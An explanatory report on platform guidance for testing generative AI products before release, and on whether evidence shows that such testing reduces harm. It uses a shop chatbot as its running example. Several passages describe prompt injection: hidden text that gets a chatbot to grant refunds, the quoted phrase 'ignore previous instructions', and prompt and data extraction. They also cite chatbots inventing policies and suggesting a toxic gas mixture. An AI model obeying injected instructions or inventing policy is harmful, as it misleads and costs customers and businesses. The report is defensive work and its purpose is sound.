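# Guidance for developers on testing generative AI before release, and the evidence that it reduces harm

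## What testing before release means and what would count as evidence

Testing before release means that a company finds out how a product behaves, and corrects it, before the public can use it. Several large technology platforms publish guidance on this for developers of generative AI, software that produces text, images or other material in answer to a request. Leading examples are Google's People + AI Guidebook and Responsible Generative AI Toolkit. The guidance covers security, privacy and safety, and is meant to reduce harm. Whether it does depends on both the quality of the advice and what happens inside companies.

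A shop's customer-service chatbot is one example of a system that can go wrong. Its replies to customers come from a language model, the kind of generative AI that produces text. The chatbot can read order records to tell customers where their parcels are, and it may be able to issue refunds. Researchers use a test called τ-bench to try out models in a simulated shop like this. According to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, the simulation has 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the model can use 15 operations, seven of which change the records.

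The chatbot could fail on safety by giving harmful advice, such as telling a customer who asks about a stubborn stain to mix two cleaning products that together give off a toxic gas. The Irish Examiner's *Supermarket AI meal planner app suggests recipe that would create deadly chlorine gas* describes a similar case, in which a New Zealand supermarket's recipe bot suggested such a mixture when customers typed in household items other than groceries.

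The shop's chatbot could fail a security test if an attacker can take control of it. For example, the attacker could write a message that the model treats as an instruction from the shop, causing the chatbot to grant refunds to anyone who asks. This is called prompt injection, and it is indirect when the attacker hides the text in material the model reads, such as an email or a product review. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026) reports a security firm's finding that attackers could get past the controls on a major retailer's shopping assistant.

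A privacy failure can happen without an attacker, for example when a customer mistypes an order number and the chatbot replies with a stranger's name and address. Models can also leak personal data through memorisation, which means storing training text closely enough that someone can make the model reproduce it.

Some problems don't fit neatly under any of these headings. For example, chatbots that lack information sometimes invent an answer that sounds like company policy, such as a refund rule. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts holding businesses to what their chatbots told customers.

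### Why ordinary software testing is not enough

In an ordinary software test, a programmer supplies an input and checks that the output matches a correct answer known in advance. When a shop's website calculates postage for a two-kilogram parcel, for example, only one amount is correct. Testers use the term "test oracle" for the rule that separates a pass from a failure. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), a column in the magazine IEEE Computer, lists four properties of language models that make such a rule hard to write: the outputs are open-ended, one input can have several acceptable answers, the answer depends heavily on context, and the same input can produce different outputs.

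The inputs are just as open. Customers can type anything, in any language, and can build up to a request over several messages. Small changes in wording matter, and failures can be rare and subtle, so by the column's estimate, real confidence often requires testing millions of inputs.

Results vary between runs because a model normally chooses each piece of text partly by chance from a set of likely continuations. A test can pass on one run and fail on the next although nobody has changed the system (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*). Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this variation in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran every task five times, using two sets of tasks, one of them simulated airline customer service. Where a model allowed it, they switched off the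 deliberate random choice. Results still varied, and models that could solve a task often failed to solve it consistently. When they reworded the instructions without changing the meaning, many models did worse, though the newest ones generally coped somewhat better.

Averages are steadier than single answers. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) simulated 100 customer complaints five times each with three models, and the overall scores moved little from run to run. A shop can estimate roughly how often its chatbot fails and still be unable to predict the reply to the next customer. Testers therefore work with a violation rate, which is the share of tested outputs that break the safety policy (a written list of what the product must not output or do). Suppose the chatbot answers a particular question dangerously one time in 20. A tester who asks once has a 95% chance of seeing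 nothing wrong, and a tester who asks 20 times still has a 36% chance of missing the fault. If a thousand customers ask, about 50 of them get the dangerous answer.

Testing is also harder because the developer often did not train the model. The supermarket behind the recipe bot, for example, built it on ChatGPT (Pekic, *New Zealand Supermarket Rolls Out AI-Based Bot To Reduce Food Waste*). *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides such an application into three layers: an outer shell of conventional code, a middle layer that assembles the text sent to the model, and the model itself, which developers typically treat as a black box. Ordinary tests work well on the shell. The shop can check that its order database refuses a request from someone who has not logged in, and much privacy protection depends on such checks. Behaviour becomes less predictable,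 and testing more expensive, with each layer inward. Faults also spread between layers. A formatting error in the outer code, for instance, can garble the text sent to the model and lead to a wrong answer for the customer.

A system's behaviour can also change after testing ends. When parcel company DPD's chatbot swore at a customer in January 2024, the company blamed an update it had made the day before, according to TechRadar's *A customer managed to get the DPD AI chatbot to swear*.

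### Testing a base model and testing a product

The base model is the general-purpose model on which the chatbot is built. The product is the whole system a customer uses, including the base model, the shop's instructions to it, any filters, the order records, the tools and the chat window. The supplier of the base model may have tested it at length, for example on whether it will explain how to make a weapon. Those tests cannot show whether the chatbot gives out strangers' addresses, because the supplier never had the shop's order records or its rules about who may see them. A model with known weaknesses can still be part of an acceptable product if the shop adds adequate safeguards, meaning extra training, filters, restrictions on permissions or anything else that prevents or limits bad behaviour.

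Published measures tend to assess parts of an AI system rather than the whole. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy from 257 academic articles, most of which predate the spread of generative AI products. About 57% of the measures assessed the model and 43% its output, with some overlap, and few assessed the whole system. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues for testing both the model and the product, because a weakness in the model suggests where to probe the product, and knowledge of the product suggests which weaknesses in the model matter.

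Developers have several methods to choose from, and most guidance recommends a mixture.

Adversarial testing is systematic testing with inputs chosen because they are likely to make the product break its safety policy. Meier-Hellstern (2023), in *Responsible AI at Google Research*, includes both malicious inputs and those that cause harm inadvertently. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI* contrasts this with standard evaluation, in which the test set mirrors normal use. So a 10% violation rate in an adversarial test does not mean that one customer in ten will get a bad answer.

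Red teaming is more open-ended. People, often with the help of software, act as attackers or as ordinary users in difficult situations to see what responses they can provoke from the system. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes the aim as imitating real attacks on complete systems.

A benchmark, such as τ-bench, is a fixed, shared set of test items that lets developers compare models. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) notes that two popular benchmarks for conversation measure what a model can do, which does not show whether an application is ready for release.

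In a staged release, the company opens the product to a small group first and widens access if the results are satisfactory. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could set minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves a system from a closed pilot to general use.

None of these methods establishes when a team has done enough testing. Huo and colleagues found no widely accepted measure of how much testing is enough for agents, models that take actions through tools, as the shop's chatbot does when it issues a refund. They also cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests covered security, privacy, performance or similar requirements.

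### Four links between guidance and harm

Guidance can reduce harm only through the people who use it, and four things have to go right:

1. Teams read the guidance and act on it.
2. Their tests find real faults.
3. Somebody fixes the faults.
4. Fewer people come to harm after release.

The shop's project could fail at any of these points. The team might read the guidance but drop the tests when the launch date is moved earlier. It might test hundreds of insults but never try another customer's order number. It might find the leak, judge it unlikely to happen, and launch anyway. Or it might fix a fault that no customer would have met, while the harm comes from something nobody tested.

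Suppose half of all teams acted on the guidance, their tests found half of the serious faults, and they fixed half of what they found. The process would then remove one serious fault in eight. Because losses at each step multiply, good evidence about a single step leaves the overall effect largely unknown. A careful team might also have run much the same tests without any guidance, in which case the faults it caught should not be counted as an effect of the guidance.

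### Bad outputs, hazards and harms

The last link is the hardest to study because tests record outputs, not the harm that may follow. A bad output is a reply or action that breaks the safety policy. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. Rismani and colleagues, borrowing from safety engineering, describe it as a state of the system in which some property has moved outside its safe range. Harm is what people actually suffer.

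A permission setting that lets the shop's chatbot open any customer's record is a hazard, even when nobody asks a question that would expose one. A reply that contains another customer's address is a bad output. If a violent former partner uses that address to find the customer, the harm is severe.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, proposed a similar division for events in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024). The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm, and an AI hazard as an event in which one could plausibly do so. Harm here includes injury, damage to property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of rights.

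A bad output can do very little damage. Fortune (2024) reported that DPD's chatbot also called itself useless and its owner the worst delivery firm in the world after a frustrated customer goaded it. That embarrassed the company, but it is hard to name anyone it hurt. The chlorine recipe was far more dangerous, but it would injure somebody only if a person followed it. When an output reveals private information, the disclosure itself can be the harm. The OECD incident monitor's entry *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025) describes a chatbot from xAI that gave out private people's home addresses and phone numbers. The monitor classed the disclosure as a violation of privacy regardless of what anyone later did with the information.

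A falling violation rate is therefore good evidence of fewer bad outputs but weaker evidence of less harm. Rismani and colleagues found no case among their 791 measures in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. Only about 27% of the measures had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends combining red teaming with field testing to learn whether the weaknesses that attackers find also turn up in regular use.

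### Usability and effectiveness

Evidence about guidance can concern its usability or its effectiveness. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) defines usability as the ease with which particular groups can apply a tool, and effectiveness as the extent to which using it causes the intended result in a given setting. A checklist would be usable but ineffective if the shop's developers found it clear, finished it in an afternoon and released the same chatbot they would have released without it. An effective tool may also be annoying to use, since some tools are meant to interrupt people's habits.

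Berman and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google Research, examined 37 publications about 27 tools for responsible AI development. Most of the evaluations concerned usability, and only four publications directly discussed claims of effectiveness. The researchers gathered the publications in late 2022, before most current guidance on generative AI existed, so the count reflects general practice in the field at that time and can't be used to judge any particular guide today.

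They also distinguish effectiveness from efficacy, which is success under ideal conditions. A developer may use a testing guide very well alone in a laboratory, with a tutorial and a free hour, but at work may need a manager's permission to spend that hour and a colleague's help to act on the result.

### Which evidence bears on which link

| Kind of evidence | What it can test | What it leaves open |
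|---|---|---|
| Documents, such as guidance and published test reports | None of the links directly; they record what a company recommends or reports having done | Whether teams followed the advice and whether it helped |
| Controlled experiments | Whether people with the guidance act on it, and whether they find or fix more faults than people without it | Whether the result holds at work, and whether harm falls |
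| Interviews and field studies | Whether teams use the guidance, and what becomes of the faults they find | How many faults the tests miss, and whether harm falls |
| Before-and-after measurements | Whether a fix lowers the violation rate and, with data from real use, whether harm falls | Whether something else caused the change |
| Case reports | Where the chain broke in a particular product | How common such failures are |

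Experiments are most useful for establishing cause. If researchers randomly assign developers to work with or without a guide, a difference in the faults they find is probably due to the guide. Berman and colleagues call this internal validity. External validity, or how well a result carries over to other people and places, is often weaker because an experiment tends to leave out the deadlines and office politics that may affect how developers use guidance. Interviews and field studies include these conditions, but they rely on what people choose to tell or show a researcher.

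Measurements after release come closest to showing whether guidance reduces harm, provided that somebody counts harms as well as outputs. But much else changes at the same time. If complaints about the shop's chatbot fall after the team adopts a guide, the reason might be that the supplier improved the base model that month or that customers stopped using the chatbot. To help separate these causes, researchers can compare the change at companies that adopted the guidance with the change over the same period at companies that did not.

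Case reports can show that a failure is possible and, if the company explains what happened, roughly how it got past testing. They can't show how often such failures happen, because nobody knows how many similar products ran without incident. They also leave out almost all of testing's successes, because problems fixed before launch seldom become public.

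## What the large platforms' guidance tells developers to do

Some of the advice from Google, Microsoft, Apple and other large platforms helps designers and product managers plan for mistakes, and some tells engineers which tests to run. Most of it is voluntary, and the companies generally leave each team to decide what test result is good enough for release.

### Google's People + AI Guidebook

Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) team published the *People + AI Guidebook* on 8 May 2019, three and a half years before ChatGPT came out. The guidebook is for product managers and user experience designers. Its six chapters follow the course of a project, from identifying users' needs to handling errors, and each comes with a worksheet.

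The second edition of Google's PAIR Guidebook came out on 18 May 2021. Its additions included design patterns (short pieces of advice with examples), case studies and a workshop kit, according to Google's tutorial for developers, *Building Trusted AI Products with the PAIR Guidebook*. The tutorial's worked example is an app that recommends films, and the guidebook also discusses apps that suggest running routes or identify plants. These products pick from a limited range of answers, so a team can list many of the possible mistakes in advance. That is much harder for a chatbot that can write anything.

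Google later revised the guidebook with generative AI in mind, and *People-centered AI*, a session at its 2024 developer conference, offered advice on generative products from the "recently updated" edition. *Principles for AI design by PAIR* (2025), on the website Design Principles FTW, reproduces five principles from the guidebook. One is to treat safety as an evolving endeavour and keep adapting safeguards, because people use a product for more complex tasks as it catches on, which can create new risks. Another is to match data and evaluation to real use as early as possible, because people's behaviour can differ in surprising ways from standard benchmarks.

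For the shop's chatbot, this would mean testing again when customers start asking which of two cleaning products is safe around a baby, even if the shop built it only to track parcels. The principles do not specify which questions the team should try or how many. The guidebook's practical exercises on errors are in the chapters and worksheets of its earlier editions.

### Looking for errors as a team

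Google PAIR's *Errors + Graceful Failure*, the chapter on errors, begins with users' expectations. A recommendation system that is useful 60% of the time could count as a success or a failure, depending on who uses it and why. The chapter then distinguishes several types of error, three of which the team records in an exercise called an error audit:

- A system limitation means that the product can't give the right answer, or any answer. The shop's chatbot might be unable to assess a photograph of a broken vase.
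- In a context error, the system works as its makers intended but misjudges what the user wants. The chatbot might keep offering a refund to someone who needs a replacement by Friday.
- In a background error, the system is wrong and neither it nor the user notices. The chatbot might quote the wrong deadline for returns to a customer who believes it.

Background errors are especially a problem for a company that relies on complaints to find faults. PAIR warns that they can have serious consequences if they go undetected for a long time, and that they distort a team's measurements of how often the system fails. It tells teams to set up a dedicated quality assurance process to stress-test the system for problems nobody has thought of, but the chapter doesn't explain how to run one.

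The accompanying worksheet, Google PAIR's *Errors + graceful failure*, allots about an hour to the error audit. PAIR suggests gathering leaders from as many parts of the project as possible in one room. The group brainstorms errors that users could encounter, adding real examples if there is a working prototype. For each error, they record what the user would see, who the user is, whether the stakes are low or high, and which of the three types it belongs to. They then work through questions about the cause and write a plan.

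Suppose the shop's team records on the worksheet that the chatbot gave a customer the wrong returns deadline. The team marks the stakes as high for expensive goods and classes the mistake as a background error. One of the worksheet's questions about causes is whether the model lacks data it needs. The team realises that nobody gave the chatbot the current returns policy, and plans to add it. It might also have the chatbot link to the policy so that customers can check the answer.

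The form works less well for a privacy leak, such as the chatbot showing one customer another's address. The team can record such a leak, but the form's questions about causes cover things like typing mistakes, users' habits, noisy data and conflicts between connected systems. None covers whether the user had permission to see the information. The form would therefore give little help in finding a leak the team had not already thought of.

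The worksheet's other exercise, on quality assurance, takes about 30 minutes. The team chooses how to monitor errors that users report, from sources such as customer service, social media, surveys and measurements inside the product, and decides how often to review them. This is useful, but it doesn't include the stress test that the chapter recommends for background errors, which users can't report because they don't notice them.

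PAIR also tells teams to assume that some people will abuse the product on purpose. It advises them to make failure safe and boring, and to avoid explaining weaknesses in too much detail. For example, an email service that explained why it had let each spam message through would teach spammers how to get past the filter. Likewise, the shop's chatbot could decline a suspicious refund request without revealing which phrase raised suspicion. This advice covers how to design the response to an attack, but a team would need other instructions to find out whether an attack works.

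PAIR recommends beta tests and pilots, in which a limited group uses an early version before the full release. Builders tend to concentrate on the "happy path", where everything goes as planned, and outsiders are more likely to depart from it. PAIR also advises teams to continue monitoring afterwards to cover new features.

Google PAIR's *Workshop Facilitator's Guide*, part of the second edition's workshop kit, provides a schedule for much of this. The full workshop takes two days, with 45 minutes for the errors audit. Preparation takes another three to five hours, spread over several weeks. Teams also discuss invented case studies. One of the five covers unintended and malicious use, but most teams do only two, so a team can complete the workshop without discussing deliberate misuse.

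The guidebook covers privacy and security mainly in its advice on data. Google PAIR's *Data Collection + Evaluation* suggests checking data for personal information, considering legal advice before using it, and planning for the possibility that an attacker obtains it. It also warns that a product can reveal something a person never agreed to share. In its example, a runner lets an app show her name beside her reviews of running routes. She often starts from the same spot, so another user could work out where she lives. PAIR recommends removing names in such cases even when people have agreed to their use. The advice is good, though a developer would have to turn it into tests.

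### What the guidebook rests on

PAIR based the recommendations in its guidebook on "data and insights" from more than a hundred people at Google, along with industry experts and academic research. That is a reasonable way to collect professional experience, but it doesn't show that teams using the guidebook release safer products than other teams.

Google also reported in its 2021 tutorial that more than 250,000 people had used the first edition, including developers, designers, product managers and students. The figure is evidence of reach, but it doesn't measure how many of these people ran an error audit or changed a product because of one.

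Google PAIR's *Case Studies* presents stories from five product teams, four of them at Google or its Jigsaw unit. PAIR describes the work as done "with or in the spirit of the Guidebook", so a given team may not have used the guidebook itself. The stories cover topics such as giving users control over photo memories and presenting flight price predictions. They may well help designers, but PAIR chose them as examples of good practice, so they can't show how often the advice fails. Researchers later interviewed practitioners about how they use the guidebook at work.

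### Technical instructions in Google's toolkit

Google's more technical advice is in its *Responsible Generative AI Toolkit*, which is for people who build with open models, which developers can download and adapt. The toolkit covers application design, model adjustment, evaluation and safeguards.

The work starts with a safety policy, which Google recommends tailoring to the product. An app that suggests family activities might ban violent content, for example, while an app that summarises science fiction ideas might need to allow it. Google offers sample rules in seven categories, including hate speech, dangerous content and sensitive personal information, and suggests considering exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic material.

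Google wants developers to write these rules in fine detail, with examples of the exceptions. If the rules are vague, the people who rate outputs will disagree about what breaks them, and the team can't tell whether the product meets its standard. For example, the sample rule on personal information forbids the application to recite details such as a private individual's email address, but the shop's chatbot may have to read a customer's own email address back to confirm an order. The shop would need to rewrite the rule so that the chatbot could give such details only to the customer they belong to, once that customer had logged in. A tester could then check both that the right customer gets the information and that a stranger doesn't.

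For evaluation, Google describes four types of test, which it takes from the technical report on its own Gemini models:

1. Development evaluations run throughout training and adjustment. The team uses adversarial questions aimed at a particular policy, or public benchmarks, to see how the model compares with its launch criteria and whether a safeguard has helped.
2. Assurance evaluations usually come at the end of a major stage, and a group outside the development team conducts them. It keeps tight control of the test questions and passes back only general findings, so that developers can't train the model to do well on those particular questions.
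3. Red teaming brings in specialists in fields such as safety, policy and security to attack the system in a less structured way.
4. In external evaluations, independent experts look for limitations, often with tests of their own design.

This arrangement suits a company that trains models. A company with three developers has no separate assurance group. It would also have little reason to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, one of the dangerous capabilities on Google's list, if the supplier had already done so. It could still apply the principle by asking a colleague from another department to write some test questions and keep them from the developers until the end.

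Google lists 11 public benchmarks and datasets that cover stereotypes, hateful or toxic language, and factual accuracy. None covers security or leaks of customer data. Google cautions that strong models score close to 99% on some benchmarks, which leaves little room to measure progress. It also tells developers to build their own test set, covering every policy for each of the product's uses.

Google's guidance covers security and privacy in a list of nine targets for red teaming. The security targets include prompt injection, tampering with training data, and attacks that make the service slow or unavailable. The privacy targets include extracting training data and finding out whether it contained a particular record. The target closest to the shop's address leak is prompt extraction, which covers the model's hidden instructions and other private information in the text it is working from.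 Google explains each target in about a sentence, so developers learn what to look for but would have to find a test procedure elsewhere.

For wider security work, the toolkit refers developers to Google's Secure AI Framework, a set of concepts for designing and protecting AI systems. Google describes the measures it covers as starting blocks and says a company will probably also have to change its organisational practices, monitoring and alerts.

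The toolkit also includes software, such as ShieldGemma, a family of classifiers that check content against safety rules, and a tool that shows two models' answers side by side. Such software can make a test or safeguard easier to adopt than written advice alone would. But a general classifier has no information about the shop's returns policy or who placed an order, so the team still has to test it inside the product.

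Another Google page for developers defines the violation rate and the blank response rate, which is how often the product gives no answer to questions it should answer. A team needs both measures, because a chatbot that refused every request would never break the safety policy but would be useless to customers. The page also sets out a workflow for adversarial testing. It still refers to the PaLM API, which Google has since replaced with Gemini, but the two measures apply just as well to newer models.

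### Advice from Microsoft, Apple and other companies

Microsoft also separates design advice from testing advice. Its *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* gives people designing AI products 18 guidelines, which cover a user's first contact with the system, normal use, moments when the system is wrong, and changes over time. One guideline is to make clear what the system can do, and another is to make the system easy to correct. A team uses a workbook to decide which guidelines matter most for its product and how to apply them.

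Following the guidelines could reduce harm. For example, a mistaken cancellation does less damage if a shop's chatbot shows the customer how to undo it. But the guidelines describe how a finished product should behave and are not a set of tests for prompt injection or data leaks.

Microsoft calls its guidelines evidence-based and explains their origin in more detail than Google PAIR does for its guidebook. The guidelines draw on more than 20 years of research, and Microsoft introduced them in a 2019 paper at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers. Researchers have since run experiments to test how the guidelines affect users.

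Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* recommends a mixed group of testers. Some should have security experience and think like attackers. Others should be ordinary users who had no part in building the product, because normal use can also produce harmful answers. Testers of a chatbot for health workers should include medical experts.

Testers begin without a list of harms, so that existing assumptions do not limit what they look for. The team then lists the problems they find, with definitions and examples. This list guides later rounds, and the team adds new problems as they come up. The team tests the base model to learn about its weaknesses, then tests the application, through the customer interface where possible. It should also test with and without safeguards to see what difference they make.

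Microsoft also tells testers to record the date, the input, the output and an identifier for reproducing the result. A shared spreadsheet is often enough. After each round, a short report lists the main problems and the plan for the next round. The shop's team could follow most of this with a few colleagues and an afternoon, although a group that small might miss attacks that an experienced security tester would try.

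If red teamers find six offensive replies, they have shown that the product can produce them, but not how common they are in use. Microsoft's guide therefore tells teams to follow the first round of manual probing with systematic measurement. It also acknowledges that its recommendations may be insufficient in some situations. The guide calls red teaming a best practice and mentions that Microsoft has done it on its own services, but it cites no comparison of harm with and without it.

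Apple's talk *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025) describes several layers of protection for apps that use the language model built into Apple's devices. Apple's own filters check what goes into the model and what comes out. The developer adds safety instructions, controls how users' text reaches the model, and deals with risks particular to the app. For instance, an app that invents bagel flavours might need an allergy warning.

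To guard against prompt injection, Apple tells developers never to put users' words or other untrusted material into their instructions, because it trained the model to give those instructions priority over other text. If the shop pasted product reviews into its instructions, an attacker who wrote a review could give the chatbot orders with the same priority as the shop's own.

Apple tells developers to collect questions that cover the app's main uses and questions that might cause safety problems, and to run them all automatically through the whole feature. People can review the answers when there are only a few, and another language model can grade larger sets. Developers should also check what the app does when Apple's filters block a request. They can repeat the tests whenever they change their instructions or Apple updates the model, to see whether anything has got worse.

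The speakers are a little inconsistent about who is responsible for safety. They tell developers that they "don't have to worry about the worst" because of the built-in filters, but also that developers remain responsible for what people experience in the app. The second statement is safer to work from, since Apple can't know whether a particular app's users have nut allergies. Apple refers developers to the generative AI section of its Human Interface Guidelines, its general manual for app designers, for more detail on design.

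The other large companies give broadly similar advice. OpenAI's page on safety best practices recommends testing with both typical inputs and attempts to break the application, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. Meta's Responsible Use Guide, first published with its Llama 2 model in 2023, covers content policies, red teaming, and filters on inputs and outputs. Amazon Web Services' Responsible AI Lens, published in 2025, includes a step in which teams define release criteria for their own application.

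### How specific the advice is

| Document | Intended reader | Risks covered | Tests named | Numerical release threshold | Stated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google PAIR: People + AI Guidebook, earlier editions | Product managers and designers | Errors, misuse, unfairness, privacy and security of data | Error audit, stress test, beta test, pilot | None | Insights from more than a hundred people at Google, industry experts and academic research |
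| Google: Responsible Generative AI Toolkit | Developers building with open models | Harmful content, bias, factual errors, security, privacy | Development, assurance and external evaluations; red teaming; benchmarks | None; mentions launch criteria | Google's practice with its Gemini models |
| Microsoft: 18 guidelines | Teams designing AI products | Poor interaction, including when the system is wrong | None in the guidelines themselves | None | More than 20 years of research and a 2019 paper |
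| Microsoft: red-teaming guide | Teams building on language models | Harmful content and security weaknesses | Open-ended and guided red teaming, then systematic measurement | None | Described as best practice |
| Apple: 2025 talk | App designers and engineers | Harmful or unsuitable content, false information, risky user input | Automated runs of quality and safety questions; checks on blocked requests | None | None given |

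The companies agree that developers should think about how their own product will be used, try hostile or difficult inputs, and keep checking after release. This agreement is some reason to take the advice seriously, since these companies run large AI services and see many attempts at misuse. But they also draw on the same research and copy ideas from one another, so their five documents are weaker evidence than five independent findings would be.

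The platforms' guidance offers less practical help with privacy than with harmful content. Developers can find sample policies, lists of benchmarks and ready-made filters for offensive or dangerous text, but much less on how to check that one customer can't obtain another's records. This may be partly because such checks depend on each company's databases and permissions, which a platform can't see.

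### Guidance from NIST and OWASP

Developers can also use guidance from organisations that don't sell AI models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its Generative AI Profile in July 2024. The profile describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including dangerous information, privacy violations and security weaknesses, and suggests more than 200 actions for managing them. Many of the actions are for managers, such as deciding who is responsible for a risk or how the organisation will record incidents. NIST also warns that existing methods of testing before release may be inadequate or may not match the conditions in which people use a product.

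OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit organisation whose lists of common software weaknesses most security testers know. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models ranks prompt injection first. Its AI Testing Guide, also from 2025, describes individual tests, with sample attacks and the response expected of a safe system. The platforms' security advice mostly lacks this level of detail.

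The shop could sensibly combine them. Its managers could use NIST's profile to decide who may approve the launch, the team could use Google's toolkit to write a safety policy, and the security tester could run OWASP's tests immediately. But reading all of them would take a small team days, and the lists partly overlap, so somebody would have to decide what to leave out.

### What is voluntary and what the law requires

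None of these documents is a law, so a company commits no offence by ignoring the People + AI Guidebook or NIST's profile. But a contract or an industry regulator may separately require testing. Microsoft notes in its red-teaming guide that the document isn't legal advice and that local rules may apply.

The United States has no general federal law requiring companies to test generative AI products before release, but ordinary laws still apply to what those products do. A shop can face a claim for misleading customers or failing to protect their data whether or not its chatbot uses AI, and a record of careful testing may help its defence.

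The European Union goes further, but its strictest duties cover only some systems. Under its AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or assesses people for loans, must test them before putting them on the market. Article 9 requires providers to test against measures and thresholds that suit the system's purpose. Providers must define these themselves before testing.

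These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Until December 2027, a company selling recruitment software in Europe can treat much of the testing guidance as preparation for a legal duty.

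An ordinary shop's chatbot would probably not count as high-risk. The company that supplies its base model may have to do adversarial testing, because the Act requires it for the most powerful general-purpose models, but that testing wouldn't cover the shop's order records.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires organisations that handle personal data, including developers, to protect it with security suited to the risk. Where appropriate, this includes a process for regularly testing whether their protections work. A European shop could therefore break the law by failing to check who can see its customers' addresses, even though no rule requires it to test whether its chatbot swears.

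### Whether guidance should set a pass mark

Suppose the shop's team tries 500 adversarial questions and 15 of the answers break its safety policy, a violation rate of 3%. The documents from Google, Microsoft and Apple would help the team measure this rate, but none of them would settle whether the team may launch.

Leaving the number out is reasonable because products differ, as Google's contrast between family activities and science fiction shows, and so do failures. Fifteen disclosures of home addresses would be a reason to stop, while 15 mildly rude replies would be a nuisance. On its measurement page, Google therefore advises teams to set performance targets through a separate risk analysis of how likely users are to meet each failure and how much harm it would do.

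Developers could also easily game a universal pass mark. The violation rate in an adversarial test depends on how hard the questions are, and the product's own team usually writes them. If every product had to score below 1%, a team at 3% could improve its safeguards or choose easier questions, which takes less work but doesn't make the product safer.

But no test result can violate guidance that sets no threshold. A manager with a launch date to meet could call the 3% acceptable, another could cancel the launch over it, and both could claim to have followed every document in the table. When almost any decision to release counts as following the guidance, it is hard to hold teams accountable, and researchers can hardly tell which teams followed it.

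Guidance could deal with much of this without setting the same numerical limit for every team. It could tell each team to write down its own limits before seeing the results, with stricter limits for more serious failures, and to name who may approve exceptions. Google comes fairly close by recommending targets for launch, but unlike the EU's rules for high-risk systems, it doesn't require teams to set them in advance.

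The team would also have to decide how many tests to run, since a small number of tests can easily miss a rare fault. Even if none of 500 independent attempts reveals an address, the true rate under those test conditions could plausibly be as high as about 0.6%.

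## Testing for harmful content, step by step

Google divides adversarial testing into stages that a small team can follow. The team lists what the product must not do, writes questions likely to make it fail, collects and labels the answers, and reports and fixes the failures. Interpreting the results is harder, because the share of answers that break the rules depends on which questions the testers chose, how many they asked and who judged the answers.

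### Listing what could go wrong

The team starts with the safety policy, and Google recommends a safeguard for every point in it. The team then lists failure modes, which are the specific ways the product could break each rule. Suppose the shop's policy prohibits dangerous advice about products, encouragement of self-harm, hateful language, sexual content and help with crime. Under dangerous advice, the chatbot might recommend mixing two cleaners that give off a toxic gas, leave out a warning about ventilation, or assure a parent that a drain unblocker is safe near a toddler. Testers can check for each of these failures more easily than for "dangerous advice" in general.

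The team also lists what people will use the chatbot for. Google asks for both common uses and unlikely but possible ones. Most of the shop's customers will track parcels or ask about returns. A few will ask what to do after splashing a product in their eyes, and occasionally a child will use a parent's account. If the team draws a grid of the five kinds of content against these uses, it can see which combinations have no questions yet.

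### Building the test set

Google suggests running public test sets to get a baseline, then looking more closely at the product's weaknesses. No public set will contain questions about the shop's own stock, so the team has to write some. Google recommends starting with dozens of hand-written examples for each category and expanding them with software. The shop might write 40 questions in each of its five categories and have a language model produce five versions of each, for a total of 1,000.

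Some of these questions should be explicitly adversarial, meaning they contain language the policy forbids or are meant to trick the model into breaking a rule. For example, a tester might tell the chatbot to play a character who hates a particular religion. Others should be implicitly adversarial, meaning they look innocent but touch on something sensitive or potentially harmful, such as "Which of your cleaners can I use together on this stain?" Google encourages testers to include such questions because a product's existing safety features will probably catch highly toxic language. A test set full of slurs would mostly test those features and could make the product look safer than it is. The stain question is also much closer to what the shop's customers will type.

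Google also wants test questions to vary in length, vocabulary, tone and sentence structure. A chatbot may refuse a blunt request and then grant it when the customer phrases it politely or as part of a story. Software can easily reword a question, but the new versions still test the same idea. Google's researchers tried to address this with a tool called AI-Assisted Red Teaming, in which people specify the concepts, regions and uses to cover and a model generates questions from that plan. Meier-Hellstern reported that it covered concepts better than some existing tools. Her team also asked community groups for ideas, to find problems that both the researchers and the software would have missed.

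Before using the set, the team should check it for duplicates, gaps and questions that could fit several labels, which can confuse the later grading.

If the shop instead sampled 1,000 real conversations, perhaps 600 would be about parcels and none would invite a dangerous answer. Such a sample is good for estimating what typical customers experience, but it would have to be enormous to include rare faults. An adversarial set finds more faults for the same effort because the testers look where they expect trouble. However, the testers also choose the mix of questions, which may not reflect normal use. Google defines the violation rate for a set balanced across harms and uses, and the shop's set has 200 questions in every category, although its customers ask about cleaning products far more often than they ask for help with fraud.

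### How many answers to collect

The team then puts the questions to the complete chatbot, with the same instructions, filters and settings that customers will get. Suppose the team asks 300 different questions about dangerous products and finds no violations. If the true violation rate on such questions were 1%, the chance of 300 clean answers would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. So the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, but it can't rule out a lower rate, such as 0.5%.

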